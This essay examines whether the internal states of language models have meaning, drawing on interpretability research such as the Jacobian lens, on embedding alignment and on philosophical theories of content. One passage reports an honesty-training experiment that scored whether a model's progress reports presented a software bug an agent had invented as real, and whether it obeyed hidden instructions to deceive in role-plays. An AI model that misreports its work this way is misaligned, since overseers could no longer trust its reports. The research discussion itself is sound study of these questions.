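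In *All or None* (2024), Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues study how much freedom of this kind there is. One of their results, which they adapt from earlier work by Roeder and colleagues, concerns two models with the same vocabulary and the same number d of entries in their final activations. The models must give exactly the same probabilities for every text. At least one of them must also meet a "diversity condition", which has two parts. Its final activations must span all d dimensions, and so must the differences g₀(y) = g(y) − g(y₀) between its output rows and the row of some chosen token y₀. If f̃ and g̃₀ belong to the second model, there is then an invertible matrix M such that

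f(x) = Mf̃(x) and g₀(y) = (M⁻¹)ᵀg̃₀(y)

for every text x and token y. A linear change of the kind described above is therefore the only possible difference between the final activations.

The main step of the proof takes the logarithm of p(y | x)/p(y₀ | x), which equals f(x) · g₀(y) because Z(x) cancels. The models agree on all the probabilities, so f(x) · g₀(y) = f̃(x) · g̃₀(y). The diversity condition guarantees d tokens whose difference vectors are linearly independent. The equations for these d tokens determine f(x) from f̃(x), with the same coefficients for every text.

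The paper's main theorem drops the diversity condition and the requirement of equal d. Two models then give the same probabilities exactly when an invertible linear transformation relates the parts of their activations and output rows that affect the predictions. The remaining parts can differ in any way.

Linear changes preserve some relations, such as whether two lines are parallel and whether a point is halfway between two others. Under the diversity condition, if the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" in one model's output table, it is also parallel in the other's. A theory that relied on such relations would be safer than one that relied on distances, which linear changes can alter.

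But Marconato and colleagues also show that this parallelism means that, whatever text comes before, the log-odds of "easy" against "easiest" are a fixed multiple of the log-odds of "lucky" against "luckiest". Strings of random characters could have the same property. So at the last layer, the geometry that behaviour fixes is a summary of which tokens the model predicts after which text. A defender of structural correspondence needs a further argument to show that this geometry represents easiness or luck.

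The theorem also requires exact agreement, which two separately trained models are unlikely to reach. It doesn't cover the middle layers, where researchers often look for features, because it treats everything between the text and the final activation as a single function f. Two networks could compute the same f with different relations among their intermediate states. After "The capital of the country north of Spain is", for example, one might first represent France and then produce "Paris", while the other produced "Paris" directly.

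Trained models may differ less than the mathematics allows. Marconato and colleagues note that their main theorem doesn't guarantee the parallel patterns researchers keep finding. They suggest that the diversity condition may often hold in practice, or that the architecture or training algorithm makes some of the equivalent models more likely than others.

### Matching without labels

If two systems share enough lopsided structure, it should be possible to match their states without knowing what any of them stands for. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this with text encoders, networks that turn a passage into one list of numbers, called an embedding. Encoders from different families give the same passage unrelated embeddings. The average cosine similarity between these embeddings was close to 0, where 1 means two vectors point the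 same way and 0 means they are perpendicular.

The researchers gave their method, vec2vec, a million embeddings from each of two encoders. The two sets came from different passages, so no embedding had a known partner in the other set. The method learns to translate each set into a shared space and from there into the other encoder's space. Other networks are trained to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, which pushes the translations to resemble the real ones as a group. Training also penalizes the translator for changing an embedding that is translated to the other space and back, and for altering the similarities between pairs of embeddings.

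The researchers then tested the translations on new passages. For each translated embedding, they checked whether the nearest of 8,192 candidates was the other encoder's embedding of the same passage. Between encoders from different families, it was 82 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the pair. A standard matching algorithm scored roughly zero on these pairs, even though it had embeddings of the same passages to match. The translations also retained much of what the passages were about. The researchers reconstructed text from translated embeddings of 50 company emails, and for some pairs of encoders this text revealed something about as many as 80 percent of the emails.

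The method was much less reliable in other conditions. Between encoders of different families, only 3 of 15 training runs reached 80 percent accuracy in the time allowed, and the main results come from the best of several runs. The translators were trained on people's questions and answers from Wikipedia, and on medical records their accuracy between different families fell to between 1 and 60 percent. Translation into the space of CLIP, a model trained partly on images, found the right match at most 35 percent of the time.

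Still, random guessing would almost never pick the right candidate out of 8,192, so the success between unlike encoders is strong evidence that their geometry, unlike the compass's, is asymmetric enough to show which embedding in one corresponds to which in the other.

Jha and colleagues' method finds which states play the same part in two systems, as someone might overlay two unlabelled maps of the same island without knowing where the island is. Their conclusion that it has learned a universal representation of meaning goes beyond what this matching shows. Both encoders learned from human text, and the method relies on both sets of embeddings coming from similar English passages. It would also pair each state of the relabelled model with its counterpart in the original, so it cannot show that "turnip" is about Paris to anyone who doubts that paired states share their content.

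An earlier paper, *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues, 2023), compared people's judgments of colour similarity with those of language models. In the human data, 426 people with typical colour vision had rated how similar pairs of colours looked, from a set of 93 colours. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 and an early version of GPT-4 for the same judgments, giving them each colour as a code for its amounts of red, green and blue. An algorithm then looked for the pairing of people's colours with a model's colours that best preserved the similarities, without using the colours' identities.

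The algorithm paired 91.4 percent of the colours correctly for GPT-4 and 11.8 percent for GPT-3.5, compared with about 1 percent by chance. It paired only 4.3 percent correctly when it matched people's ratings to distances in a standard colour space, although those distances correlated with the ratings almost as well as GPT-4's answers did (0.71 against 0.77). A high correlation therefore doesn't guarantee that the algorithm can match individual colours. But the comparison used GPT-4's written ratings, not its activations, so it concerns the structure of the model's answers rather than of its internal states.

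The study also included 257 people with red-green colour blindness. When the algorithm matched their ratings to those of people with typical vision, it paired only 7.5 percent of the colours correctly. This is a difficulty for the view that similarity alone fixes content, because both groups looked at the same colours, and it seems natural to say that both were judging the same tomato-red patch. A defender could answer that the two groups represent colours differently, which is plausible for the shades that one group cannot tell apart. But it would be strange to conclude that a colour-blind person's judgment about a red patch isn't about that patch. The content of the judgment seems to depend partly on what the person was looking at, which is not a relation among their states.

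### From text to the world

A chatbot trained only on text has never seen anything. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this in 2020 with a story that Williams retells. Two English speakers on separate islands telegraph each other. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually answers in place of one of the speakers. It may reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it has never encountered a coconut in connection with the word. Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus doesn't understand the messages it sends.

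Some philosophers answer that the octopus's internal states could mirror the relations among coconuts and other things. Williams objects that the use of words also mirrors the world. People use "turquoise" and "navy" in ways that partly follow how the colours look, so a model that had captured only those patterns of use would match the colours as a side effect.

He therefore proposes two conditions, building on Shea's work. The first, causal sensitivity, requires later processing to respond to the relations among the states. The second, success relevance, requires the system's success at its tasks to depend on how closely those relations match the relations in the world. This second condition rules out coincidental matches. Distances among the states in a frog's brain might happen to match distances among asteroids in another galaxy, but that match would not help explain how the frog catches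 flies.

Williams cites some evidence of causal sensitivity from an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in which models answered a question about the capital of Poland after seeing one about France. In certain layers, the models added a vector that changed the leading answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector while a model was processing other prompts, it could turn "China" into "Beijing". The vector had no effect in 37 percent of cases. The experiment shows that the same step from country to capital often works for many countries. Williams admits it is more speculative to say the model works out this step by comparing France with Paris.

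Success relevance depends on what counts as success, which Williams defines by how the model was trained. Initial training rewards a model for predicting the next token, and later training on human ratings rewards answers that people judge to be true or helpful. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone noticed, "Warsaw" would still be a successful prediction of what people write, but it would be a false answer to the question of what Poland's capital is.

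Chen and colleagues (2023) came close to testing this condition. They trained a probe to read a city's latitude and longitude from a model's activations. When they pushed the activations away from the correct coordinates, the model became much worse at naming the city's country. Williams points out that the researchers scored the answers for truth, although their models had only learned to predict text. He also notes that they didn't test whether a match with patterns of word use would have explained the results better.

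He suggests an experiment to compare the two explanations. "Australia" may well occur with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", so word use would not match the actual relation between countries and capitals. Researchers could move a model's states closer to the pattern of word use or to the actual relation, and see which change improves its performance more. Even a model trained only to predict text might do better with the actual relation, because it could represent the real capitals and depart from them when imitating someone who is bad at geography.

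This is a good way to separate the two explanations where they disagree, but in most cases, as with France and Paris, word use and geography agree, and the experiment would have nothing to compare. Williams could reply that if a single mechanism handles all countries, what researchers learn from Australia applies to France as well. The human ratings are a harder problem, because if every rater believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would reward "Sydney", and the model's success would depend on matching people's beliefs rather than the facts. Williams would have to say that ratings favour true answers often enough for truth to explain what the model learned.

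Even if a model passed the test, the relations among its states alone would not have fixed their meaning. Suppose a chatbot whose answers people rate uses the four compass states to say which direction one city lies from another. It uses corner 1 when it correctly prints "north" for the direction from Rome to Oslo, and corner 2 when it correctly prints "east" for the direction from Berlin to Warsaw. These two answers narrow the square to one reading, but only because "north" and "east" already mean north and east to the raters.

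## Whether a state's job inside the model fixes its meaning

Each of the four compass states had a job. Corner 1, for example, led the model to print "north". Perhaps a state's job gives it its meaning. This job, or causal role, consists of the state's causes and effects inside the system. A state might be about rain because talk of dark clouds produces it and it leads the model to recommend an umbrella, regardless of which other states lie near it.

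### Conceptual role semantics

Philosophers call this view conceptual role semantics, and Gilbert Harman and Ned Block developed its best-known versions in the 1980s. The usual example is "and". Someone who accepts that it is cold and late will also accept that it is cold, and will accept the whole if they accept each half separately. On this view, a mental state means "and" because it plays this role in a person's reasoning.

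Harman used "long-armed" roles, which include the thinker's surroundings, so the role of a thought about rain includes the rain that causes it and the dry coat that results from acting on it. Block used "short-armed" roles, which stay inside the head, and added a separate factor to explain what the thought refers to. In the copy of the English model in which an engineer swapped "hot" and "cold", each state inside the layers does exactly what its counterpart does in the original, so their short-armed roles are the same. Their long-armed roles differ because a reader who sees "cold" where the original would have printed "hot" may drink something that burns her tongue.

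Causal role is also different from similarity. "Hot" and "cold" occur in much the same sentences, so their activations may be close together, but "hot" should lead the model to advise letting the soup cool, and "cold" to advise heating it. Similarity has no direction, whereas a thought about smoke can lead to the conclusion that there is a fire without the reverse being true.

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) apply conceptual role semantics to models in reply to the story of the octopus that has never encountered a coconut. They argue that reference can't be the whole of meaning, even for a term as ordinary as "postage stamp". A country could make its stamps of clear glass, or larger than a house, and people would still recognize them as stamps. Roughly, something is a stamp because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter so that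 the letter gets delivered. When credit cards became a new form of payment, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

A model that has learned how stamps, letters and payment go together would then have part of the concept. Piantadosi and Hill think text can teach this because human concepts helped produce it. They think a learner can work back from the text to the concepts, as people worked out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. They treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role. They also hold that nobody can tell what a model means from its architecture or training data alone, because the answer depends on how its internal states relate to one another. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar position from Ellie Pavlick, who argued in 2023 that researchers should settle the matter by studying a model's representations rather than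 relying on thought experiments alone.

But much of the internal evidence that Piantadosi and Hill cite is about similarity, such as the match between colour words and colour space. Their other evidence is that models answer questions and continue stories well, but that doesn't show which states are responsible. To establish a state's role, researchers have to change it and see what else changes.

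Hattiangadi and Schoubye's remark about electrical circuits suggests that even a complete description of the roles might leave the meaning open. Suppose a circuit's output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. If high stands for true, the circuit computes "and". If high stands for false, its output is false only when both inputs are false, so it computes "or". The circuit behaves the same way on both readings, so something outside it has to determine which reading is correct, such as a printer that prints "yes" when the voltage is high.

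Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised a different objection in 1992. If all of a concept's connections contribute to its meaning, two people who disagree about stamps mean different things by "stamp", and training a model on one more news story changes the meaning of many of its states. Piantadosi and Hill accept that meanings change gradually, as the concept of water did when people discovered that water is H₂O. On their view, two systems can share a meaning to varying degrees. That seems reasonable, but it means a one-word description of a state will usually be approximate.

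### Information, use and error

In 2023, Jacqueline Harding proposed three tests for whether a model's activation represents a property, such as the language of a passage. The activation must carry information about the property. The model must use that information to perform the task. And the activation must be able to misrepresent the property.

A probe tests only for information. *Use and usability* (2026) points out that information a probe can read in one part of a system may be unable to reach the parts that would need it.

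Whether a state can misrepresent is harder to test. Harding requires that it can, because she wants correct representations to explain a system's successes and incorrect ones to explain its failures. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the requirement, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. A correct state can indeed precede a wrong answer if a later layer distorts it. But without some standard of error, Fodor's disjunction problem remains.

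*Use and usability* suggests that such a standard could come from the task or from the format in which later processing can use the information. If only a linear readout counts as usable, even the best linear readout of "singular" will get a few sentences wrong, and one could count these errors as misrepresentations. But this standard depends on which property the researchers choose to read out. For example, Fodor's horse is an error for a readout of "dog" but not for a readout of "dog or horse in bad light".

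### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) goes well beyond probing. The researchers did most of the experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's own models. They developed the Jacobian lens, a method that labels an activation with the words it tends to make the model say, now or later.

The method starts with a tiny change to the activation h at layer ℓ and position t. The change spreads through the remaining layers and alters the final activation at that position and at later ones. A table of numbers called the Jacobian matrix records how much each entry of the final activation changes for a small change in each entry of the earlier one. The researchers average this matrix over positions and over a thousand prompts:

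J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all prompts and all t′ ≥ t.

To read an activation h from layer ℓ, they multiply it by this average matrix and then apply the model's usual last steps:

lens(h) = softmax(U norm(J_ℓ h)).

Here "norm" is the model's rescaling step and U is its output table. The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens serve as the activation's label.

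The averaging removes effects that depend on one text. Suppose strengthening a direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.4 in one prompt and 0.2 in another, but raises the score of "Tuesday" by 0.6 in the first and lowers it by 0.6 in the second. The average is 0.3 for "spider" and 0 for "Tuesday", so the direction gets the label "spider".

*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives an example from a small Google model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In layers 22 to 24 the lens ranked "spiders" first, although the word was not in the prompt, and then it shifted to words such as "legs". The logit lens, an older method that leaves out J_ℓ and applies the output steps directly to the intermediate activation, showed "spider" only after layer 26.

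The lens also provides a way to intervene. Each row of the matrix UJ_ℓ is a direction for one token. To exchange two words, the researchers make their directions the columns of a matrix V and compute c = V⁺h, which gives the amount of each direction in h. (V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V.) They then replace h with

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c),

where σ swaps the two entries of c. The part of h at right angles to both directions stays the same.

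When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Sonnet 4.5 answered "8". After researchers swapped the "spider" direction inside the model for the "ant" direction, it answered "6". They tried the same kind of swap on fifty questions with an unspoken middle step, and in 70 percent of cases the model's top answer became the one that fitted the new word. Swapping the middle step worked best in earlier layers than those where swapping the answer worked best. This suggests that the model used the middle step to compute the answer, rather than that the "spider" direction simply contained some of the answer "8". The results are good evidence that the "spider" state has a causal role, in which a description of web-spinning produces the state and the state leads to the number of a spider's legs.

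### Two jobs for the same fact

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages without naming their language, and swapped the direction for that language with the direction for another. When they swapped Spanish with French for a Spanish passage, the model identified the passage as French. Its answer for a famous author who wrote in the language changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, and its word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour".

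When the researchers asked the model to continue the passage, however, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It also still noticed a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text. The results were similar across eight passages, although "Spanish" and the other language names appeared in the lens about equally often in all the tasks.

The model therefore has at least two ways of using the fact that the text is Spanish. The direction labelled "Spanish" matters when the model names the language or draws conclusions from it, but something else keeps the model writing in Spanish. Harding's test for use gives different results for the same direction depending on the task. *Representation in large language models* says that a general account should avoid making representation relative to a task. But a role theorist can accept the difference, because one state works like a belief that the text is Spanish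 and the other more like a habit of writing Spanish.

In a similar experiment, a model continued a passage with lines of a fixed width. It broke the lines at about the right place, but no number words appeared in the lens. When asked how long the lines were, it answered "46", and number words appeared. Swapping the forties for the sixties changed that answer to "65" but did not move the line breaks. The model was evidently tracking the length somehow, so information can have a job without being in a form that the lens can show as words.

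Gurnee and colleagues approximate each activation with a small number of the lens's word directions, usually no more than 25. This part never accounts for more than 10 percent of the variation in the activations. They compare it to the "workspace" that one theory of consciousness attributes to the brain. Despite its small share of the variation, it can still affect the model's answers more than the rest does. For 90 questions with a hidden middle step, the researchers built a direction for that step without using the lens, then split it into a part made up of word directions and a remainder. Swapping the first part changed the answer in 61 percent of cases. Swapping the remainder, which carried most of the variation, changed it in 28 percent, and this fell to 6 percent when the researchers held the word directions at their original values.

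### Whether the words fix the states

These results might suggest that the words give the states their meaning, because each direction comes with a word and these directions account for most of the model's reasoning.

An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues counts against the simplest version of this idea. They gave a model prompts that described a country without naming it, such as a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. The model had to name either that country or a different one. On 63 items where it reliably did both, they removed the direction for the implied word ("France" in this example). In the late layers, this made the model less likely to say "France" in either task. In earlier layers, it hardly affected the model's answers when the task was to name the country described, but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed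 to avoid it. Removing the direction for a different country had a much smaller effect.

The earlier state gets the label "France" because on average it makes the model say "France", but here it helped the model avoid the word. Its job seems to be tracking which country the sentence described, so that other parts of the model can either name that country or avoid naming it. A thought about France can support both uses, unlike a mere tendency to say the word.

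The relabelled model gives a more general reason to distinguish a state's job from the word the lens attaches to it. Suppose someone applies the lens to the copy trained on cipher, using a thousand prompts in cipher. The copy's layers match the original's, so J_ℓ is the same, and only the tokens attached to the scores differ. The lens labels the original's state "Paris" and the copy's "turnip", even though the two states have the same causes and effects inside the layers. On a short-armed theory, the two states have the same content despite their different labels.

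Words can still affect which direction inside the model carries a given meaning. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a review by Neel Nanda, who leads the team studying the internals of language models at Google DeepMind. He suggests that the many parts of a model that read and write a concept need to use the same direction for it, and that it hardly matters which one. The direction that leads to the output word is a natural candidate, because training reinforces it in many contexts. This would explain why the lens works without implying that the "basketball" direction gets its meaning from the word.

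The lens also misses concepts that have no single token. In one test, blackmail showed up only as "black", and photosynthesis as "phot". The researchers built directions for whole words by averaging the activations from passages in which each word would come next. When they used these directions to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven, the model changed the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Swapping the directions for the first fragments of the names didn't work. The model was already using its state for Tchaikovsky, although the lens had no label for it.

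Nanda and two colleagues found the opposite case in Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model whose vocabulary has single tokens for some whole Chinese phrases. Tokens meaning "what does it mean" appeared in the lens when the text was ambiguous. When the researchers steered the model away from these tokens, it missed puns more often, for example responding to "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" by praising the nutritional value of eggs. Nanda calls these results preliminary, but suspects that models with English vocabularies have similar states that the lens can't label.

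The best evidence that words can shape states comes from a training experiment. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, partway through ten thousand tasks and asked it to reflect, for instance on what the most honest thing to do would be. They showed the model some of Anthropic's written principles while it wrote these reflections. They then removed the principles and trained it to write the same reflections, but not to continue the tasks.

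After training, the researchers tested the model without interrupting it. The model had to write a progress report on each of 27 transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had invented one. Scores ranged from 0 for admitting this to 1 for presenting the bug as real. Training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07, and words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more common in the lens. Removing 176 directions for such words raised the score to 0.22 but left the untrained model at 0.25. In a second test of 100 role-plays with a hidden instruction to deceive, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing word directions raised it only to 0.23.

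Training a model in what it would say therefore changed what it did. Nanda considers this weak evidence for the paper's account of the lens, since researchers could have tried the same training because of other theories. He also warns, in discussing a different experiment, that removing word directions may affect behaviour partly by stopping the model from writing those words. That could have happened here too, because an honest report needs some of the vocabulary of honesty.

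Even taken at face value, the effect concerns how the model acquired its states. A child may learn about fairness from a book, but that doesn't settle whether her later thoughts are about fairness because of the book's words. Training the relabelled model on the same reflections in cipher would change its layers in the same way, without any of the familiar words for honesty. A language-first philosopher can reply that meaning depends on how a community uses words, and that the cipher would have the same use. But that reply relies on the practice behind the words, which the lens doesn't measure.

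### Results from other models

Nanda's team also tried to repeat the main experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 prompts instead of a thousand. He concluded that the core claims held up, but the individual results were mixed. Swapping words shifted the model's reports slightly in the expected direction. The lens revealed hidden intermediate steps in tasks that involved several languages or a typo. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, perhaps because of experimental mistakes or because the model was weaker.

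On questions with a hidden middle step, swapping that step changed the answers somewhat, but swapping the answer itself worked better. Nanda thinks his questions may have been too easy, with pairs like France and Paris whose directions are closely related. In that case, swapping France for another country also partly swaps the capital directly, so a successful swap doesn't show that the model computes the capital from the country. He thinks this is unlikely to explain Anthropic's results, because the timing across layers was different there.

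*JLence*, a personal software project, tested four smaller models with up to 9 billion parameters. It reproduced several of the lens's readings but not the split between reasoning about Spanish and writing it. In these models, the swap also turned the continuation into fluent French. The project's method differed from Anthropic's in some respects, so model size may not be the only reason for the different result. For now, the evidence that one state represents Spanish for reasoning while another keeps the text in Spanish comes from Anthropic's models.

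*JLence* also found a direction whose label was too narrow. Exchanging "France" for "China" in a 9-billion-parameter Google model changed its answer for the capital of France to Beijing, as expected. But the same exchange in a prompt about Germany also made "Beijing" the most likely answer, with a probability of 0.72. This did not happen in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. So in the Google model, the direction labelled "France" seems to work more like one for European countries.

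### Concepts in several languages

If a state's job fixes its content, a model that speaks several languages could use one state for a concept in all of them. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Clément Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving models prompts to translate single words and copying an activation from one prompt into another. For example, the first might be a prompt to translate "lemon" into Italian and the second a prompt to translate "book" into Chinese. They could change either the concept or the output language without changing the other.

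They then averaged the activations for the same concept across several languages. The models translated the concept better with this average than with an activation from a single language. If each language had its own separate state for "lemon", the average would probably be a poor substitute for any of them, so this result is strong evidence that the models share a state, or a large part of one, across languages.

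Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) reached a conclusion that sounds different in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think in English?* They used the logit lens on sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. For words that carry a lot of meaning, the intermediate activations were often closest to English words before the model produced the word in the other language. Steering also worked better with directions computed from English text, even when the model was reading and writing another language.

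Gurnee and colleagues report a similar case. When they asked Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the English word "big" appeared in the lens before the model printed the Chinese word. When they swapped the English "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer", the model printed the Chinese word for "long". Nanda doubts that this is strong evidence that the model is using English in particular, because the English and Chinese directions for the same word may be very similar. English tokens may also get more extreme scores in general, which would push them to the top of the list.

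The two sets of results are compatible. A state could be closest to the English word "lemon" and still do the same job when the model processes Italian or Chinese. Its closeness to the English word would then be a property of the vehicle, probably due to the large share of English in the training data. English might also affect the content. French, for example, has separate words for a river that reaches the sea (*fleuve*) and one that joins another river (*rivière*), while English usually calls both "river". Suppose a model is translating between two languages that make this distinction. If the distinction disappeared in the middle layers, that would be good evidence that the model's concepts are English ones. If it was still there, the English word would just be too coarse a label for the model's states.

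### Whether any network can have any role

All of these arguments assume that a network's states really have the roles that researchers find in them. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter and colleagues question a common test of this assumption. Researchers write down an algorithm that the network might be using and look for a map between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations. They then run the network on two inputs, copy the part of the activations that corresponds to a variable from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

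Most researchers allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under assumptions they consider reasonable, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm. One assumption is that different inputs leave the network in different states. A complicated enough map can then recover the input from the state, compute the algorithm's variables itself, and return a new state that happens to produce the required output. Newman's objection to bare structure therefore applies to causal roles too.

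They also showed this in practice with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". For language models with random weights, which cannot do the task, they found maps that passed the test 100 percent of the time.

Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that even a rock carries out every simple computation if we can choose freely which of its physical states counts as which step. David Chalmers answered that a computer must be something that would also do the right thing on inputs it never receives, and a rock would not. This is only a partial answer here, because swapping activations already tests what the network would do in other conditions, and the complicated maps pass that test.

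Restricting the maps helps more. The next part of a transformer usually begins by multiplying the activation by a matrix, so it can most easily use information that lies along a straight line. This is a good reason to prefer linear maps, but it doesn't show that models encode everything linearly. Sutter and colleagues argue that the test depends on some such assumption about how models encode information, and can't supply it. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Atticus Geiger, Harding and Thomas Icard (2025) argue that it is best to consider these issues together with generalization and prediction. A map that researchers fit on some cases should then also predict what happens in others.

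The Jacobian lens does fairly well by this standard, because the researchers compute its directions once, from general text, before choosing an experiment. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that the same exchange of "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. We would not expect a map that did all the computation for one task to succeed on the others. But in a larger set of 192 trials, such exchanges produced the expected answer only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. At ordinary strength they worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with numbers. So the evidence for a shared state is strong for countries and weak for numbers, though the lens may fail to capture the states for numbers.

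A state's role can pass such tests without settling what the state represents, because the disjunction problem arises for a state's effects as well as its triggers. In the Google model, the direction labelled "France" also affects answers about Germany. The direction might represent France, which would make that effect a fault, or it might represent European countries, which would make the label wrong. To call the effect a mistake, a role theorist has to say what the state is supposed to do, as well as what it does.

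## Whether training history and the language community fix it

What a state is supposed to do may depend on where it came from. A failing heart is still supposed to pump blood, because pumping blood is why animals have hearts. Someone who calls a beech an elm makes a mistake because other English speakers use "elm" for a different tree. Externalism is the view that content depends partly on outside facts, such as a state's history or how a community uses a word.

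### Twin Earth and arthritis

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) retells the best-known argument for externalism, Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is made of XYZ instead of H₂O, though it looks and tastes like water. Before anyone on either planet knows any chemistry, people on both have the same beliefs about the liquid they call "water", but the word refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. When chemists later analysed water, they discovered what it was made of and did not change the meaning of the word. So the word's reference depends on which liquid people had been using it for.

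In 1979 Tyler Burge extended the point from words to thoughts. In his example, a man who has had arthritis in his wrists and ankles for years, and has many true beliefs about it, comes to fear that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and he accepts that his belief about arthritis was false. Burge then supposed that the same man, with the same body and experiences, had grown up in a community that used "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, including the one in his thigh. Burge concluded that the man would then have had a true belief about a different condition, so the content of his thought depends on how the people around him use the word.

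Language models allow the same kind of case. Suppose we start with two identical untrained networks and train one on Earth's libraries and the other on Twin Earth's, all written before anyone knew chemistry. The texts match letter for letter, so the same training procedure gives both networks the same weights. If externalism is true of their states, a state in one network could be about H₂O while its counterpart in the other is about XYZ. Unlike the relabelled model, which keeps the numbers but changes the words, these networks share both numbers and words, so no probe, steering experiment or verbalizer could detect the difference.

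The same applies to more ordinary cases. Two power stations of the same design might have identical maintenance logs, but "pump 3" in each log would refer to the pump at the station the log came from. An externalist therefore cannot determine what a model's states are about by examining the model alone.

### What training selects a state to track

A model's past could fix what its internal states mean, either through its training or through the history of the words it learned from. The theory that best fits training is teleosemantics, which Landau and Keren associate above all with the philosophers Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske. On this view, a state represents whatever evolution or learning selected it to track. If a brain state persisted because it helped people respond to dogs, it represents dogs, and its response to a horse in bad light is an error. Such errors may even be common, because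 something can have a function it rarely performs. Millikan often gave the example of sperm, whose function is to reach an egg even though most never do.

Millikan explained a state's meaning by looking at what uses the state. A honeybee's dance leads other bees to nectar only if it matches the nectar's location, so the dance is about where the nectar is. Dretske explained meaning through learning. For example, a dog that hears its lead rattle before every walk learns to run to the door at the sound. The dog's inner state comes to control the running because it indicates a walk, and from then on its function is to indicate one. Nicholas Shea also allows functions to come from design, which makes the theory easier to apply to artificial systems.

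History does not always fix a single content. Toads have an internal state that responds to small, dark, moving things and makes the toad snap. Karen Neander holds that the state represents small, dark, moving things. On Millikan's approach it would represent food, since only food benefited toads. If a toad snaps at a dark, inedible pellet that an experimenter rolls past, the toad has made an error on Millikan's account but not on Neander's, although both accounts start from the same evolutionary history.

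In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that training is close enough to natural selection for teleosemantics to apply, because it keeps the weights that reduce a model's errors. Unlike random mutation, training changes weights in the direction that reduces error, but Goldstein and Levinstein do not think this difference matters, since training and natural selection both provide a standard for success. Training also selects weights, while the states in question last only as long as the model is processing a text. This does not seem to matter either, because natural selection acts on genes, and a toad's brain states are also temporary.

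Selection is one of five conditions in their survey of theories of representation. The others are that a state carries information, affects behaviour, takes part in recognizable reasoning and belongs to a structure that mirrors the world. They find evidence that language models meet all five, and conclude there is a strong case that models represent the world. But a state could meet all five conditions and still have a different content under each theory. For example, structure alone allowed eight possible readings of the compass states, while their training might have favoured just one.

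### The vector grounding problem

Stevan Harnad asked in 1990 how the symbols in a computer could mean anything apart from what people read into them. He compared the computer to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which characters lead only to more characters. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) raise the same question about a network's activations. The network handles them purely as numbers, so how could they refer to dogs or uranium without somebody interpreting them?

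Part of the difficulty is that researchers use "grounding" for several different connections. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five:

- referential grounding connects a representation to a thing in the world;
- sensorimotor grounding connects it to perceptions and movements;
- relational grounding connects it to other words;
- communicative grounding connects one speaker's use of it to another's;
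- epistemic grounding connects it to stored information, such as a database.

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other kinds of grounding only connect one representation to another. If a mental image gives the word "dog" its meaning, something must still make that image an image of a dog.

The 2023 version of the paper describes a thought experiment in which implants record everything millions of people perceive and do, and engineers train a network to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would learn how the word "dog" goes with barking and wet fur, but it would have been trained only on recordings, just as a language model is trained only on text. So adding images or sounds to a model's training data does not automatically ground its states.

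The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions for referential grounding. A state must have a suitable causal and informational connection to what it represents, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

The first condition is easier for a language model to meet. Cats cause people to write about cats, and Goldstein and Levinstein point out that this text then causes activations in the model, so a causal chain runs from cats to the model. The chain is indirect, but people also learn about quarks and ancient cities from other people, as Coelho Mollo and Millière note in a later summary of their argument.

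Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, reply that models get round the grounding problem without solving it, by using content that people have already grounded. They compare two ways for a person in situation h to reach conclusions. The person can consult reliable texts and draw a set of propositions P_human(h), or prompt a model and interpret its output, which gives P_AI(h). The model's answer is sound if

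P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

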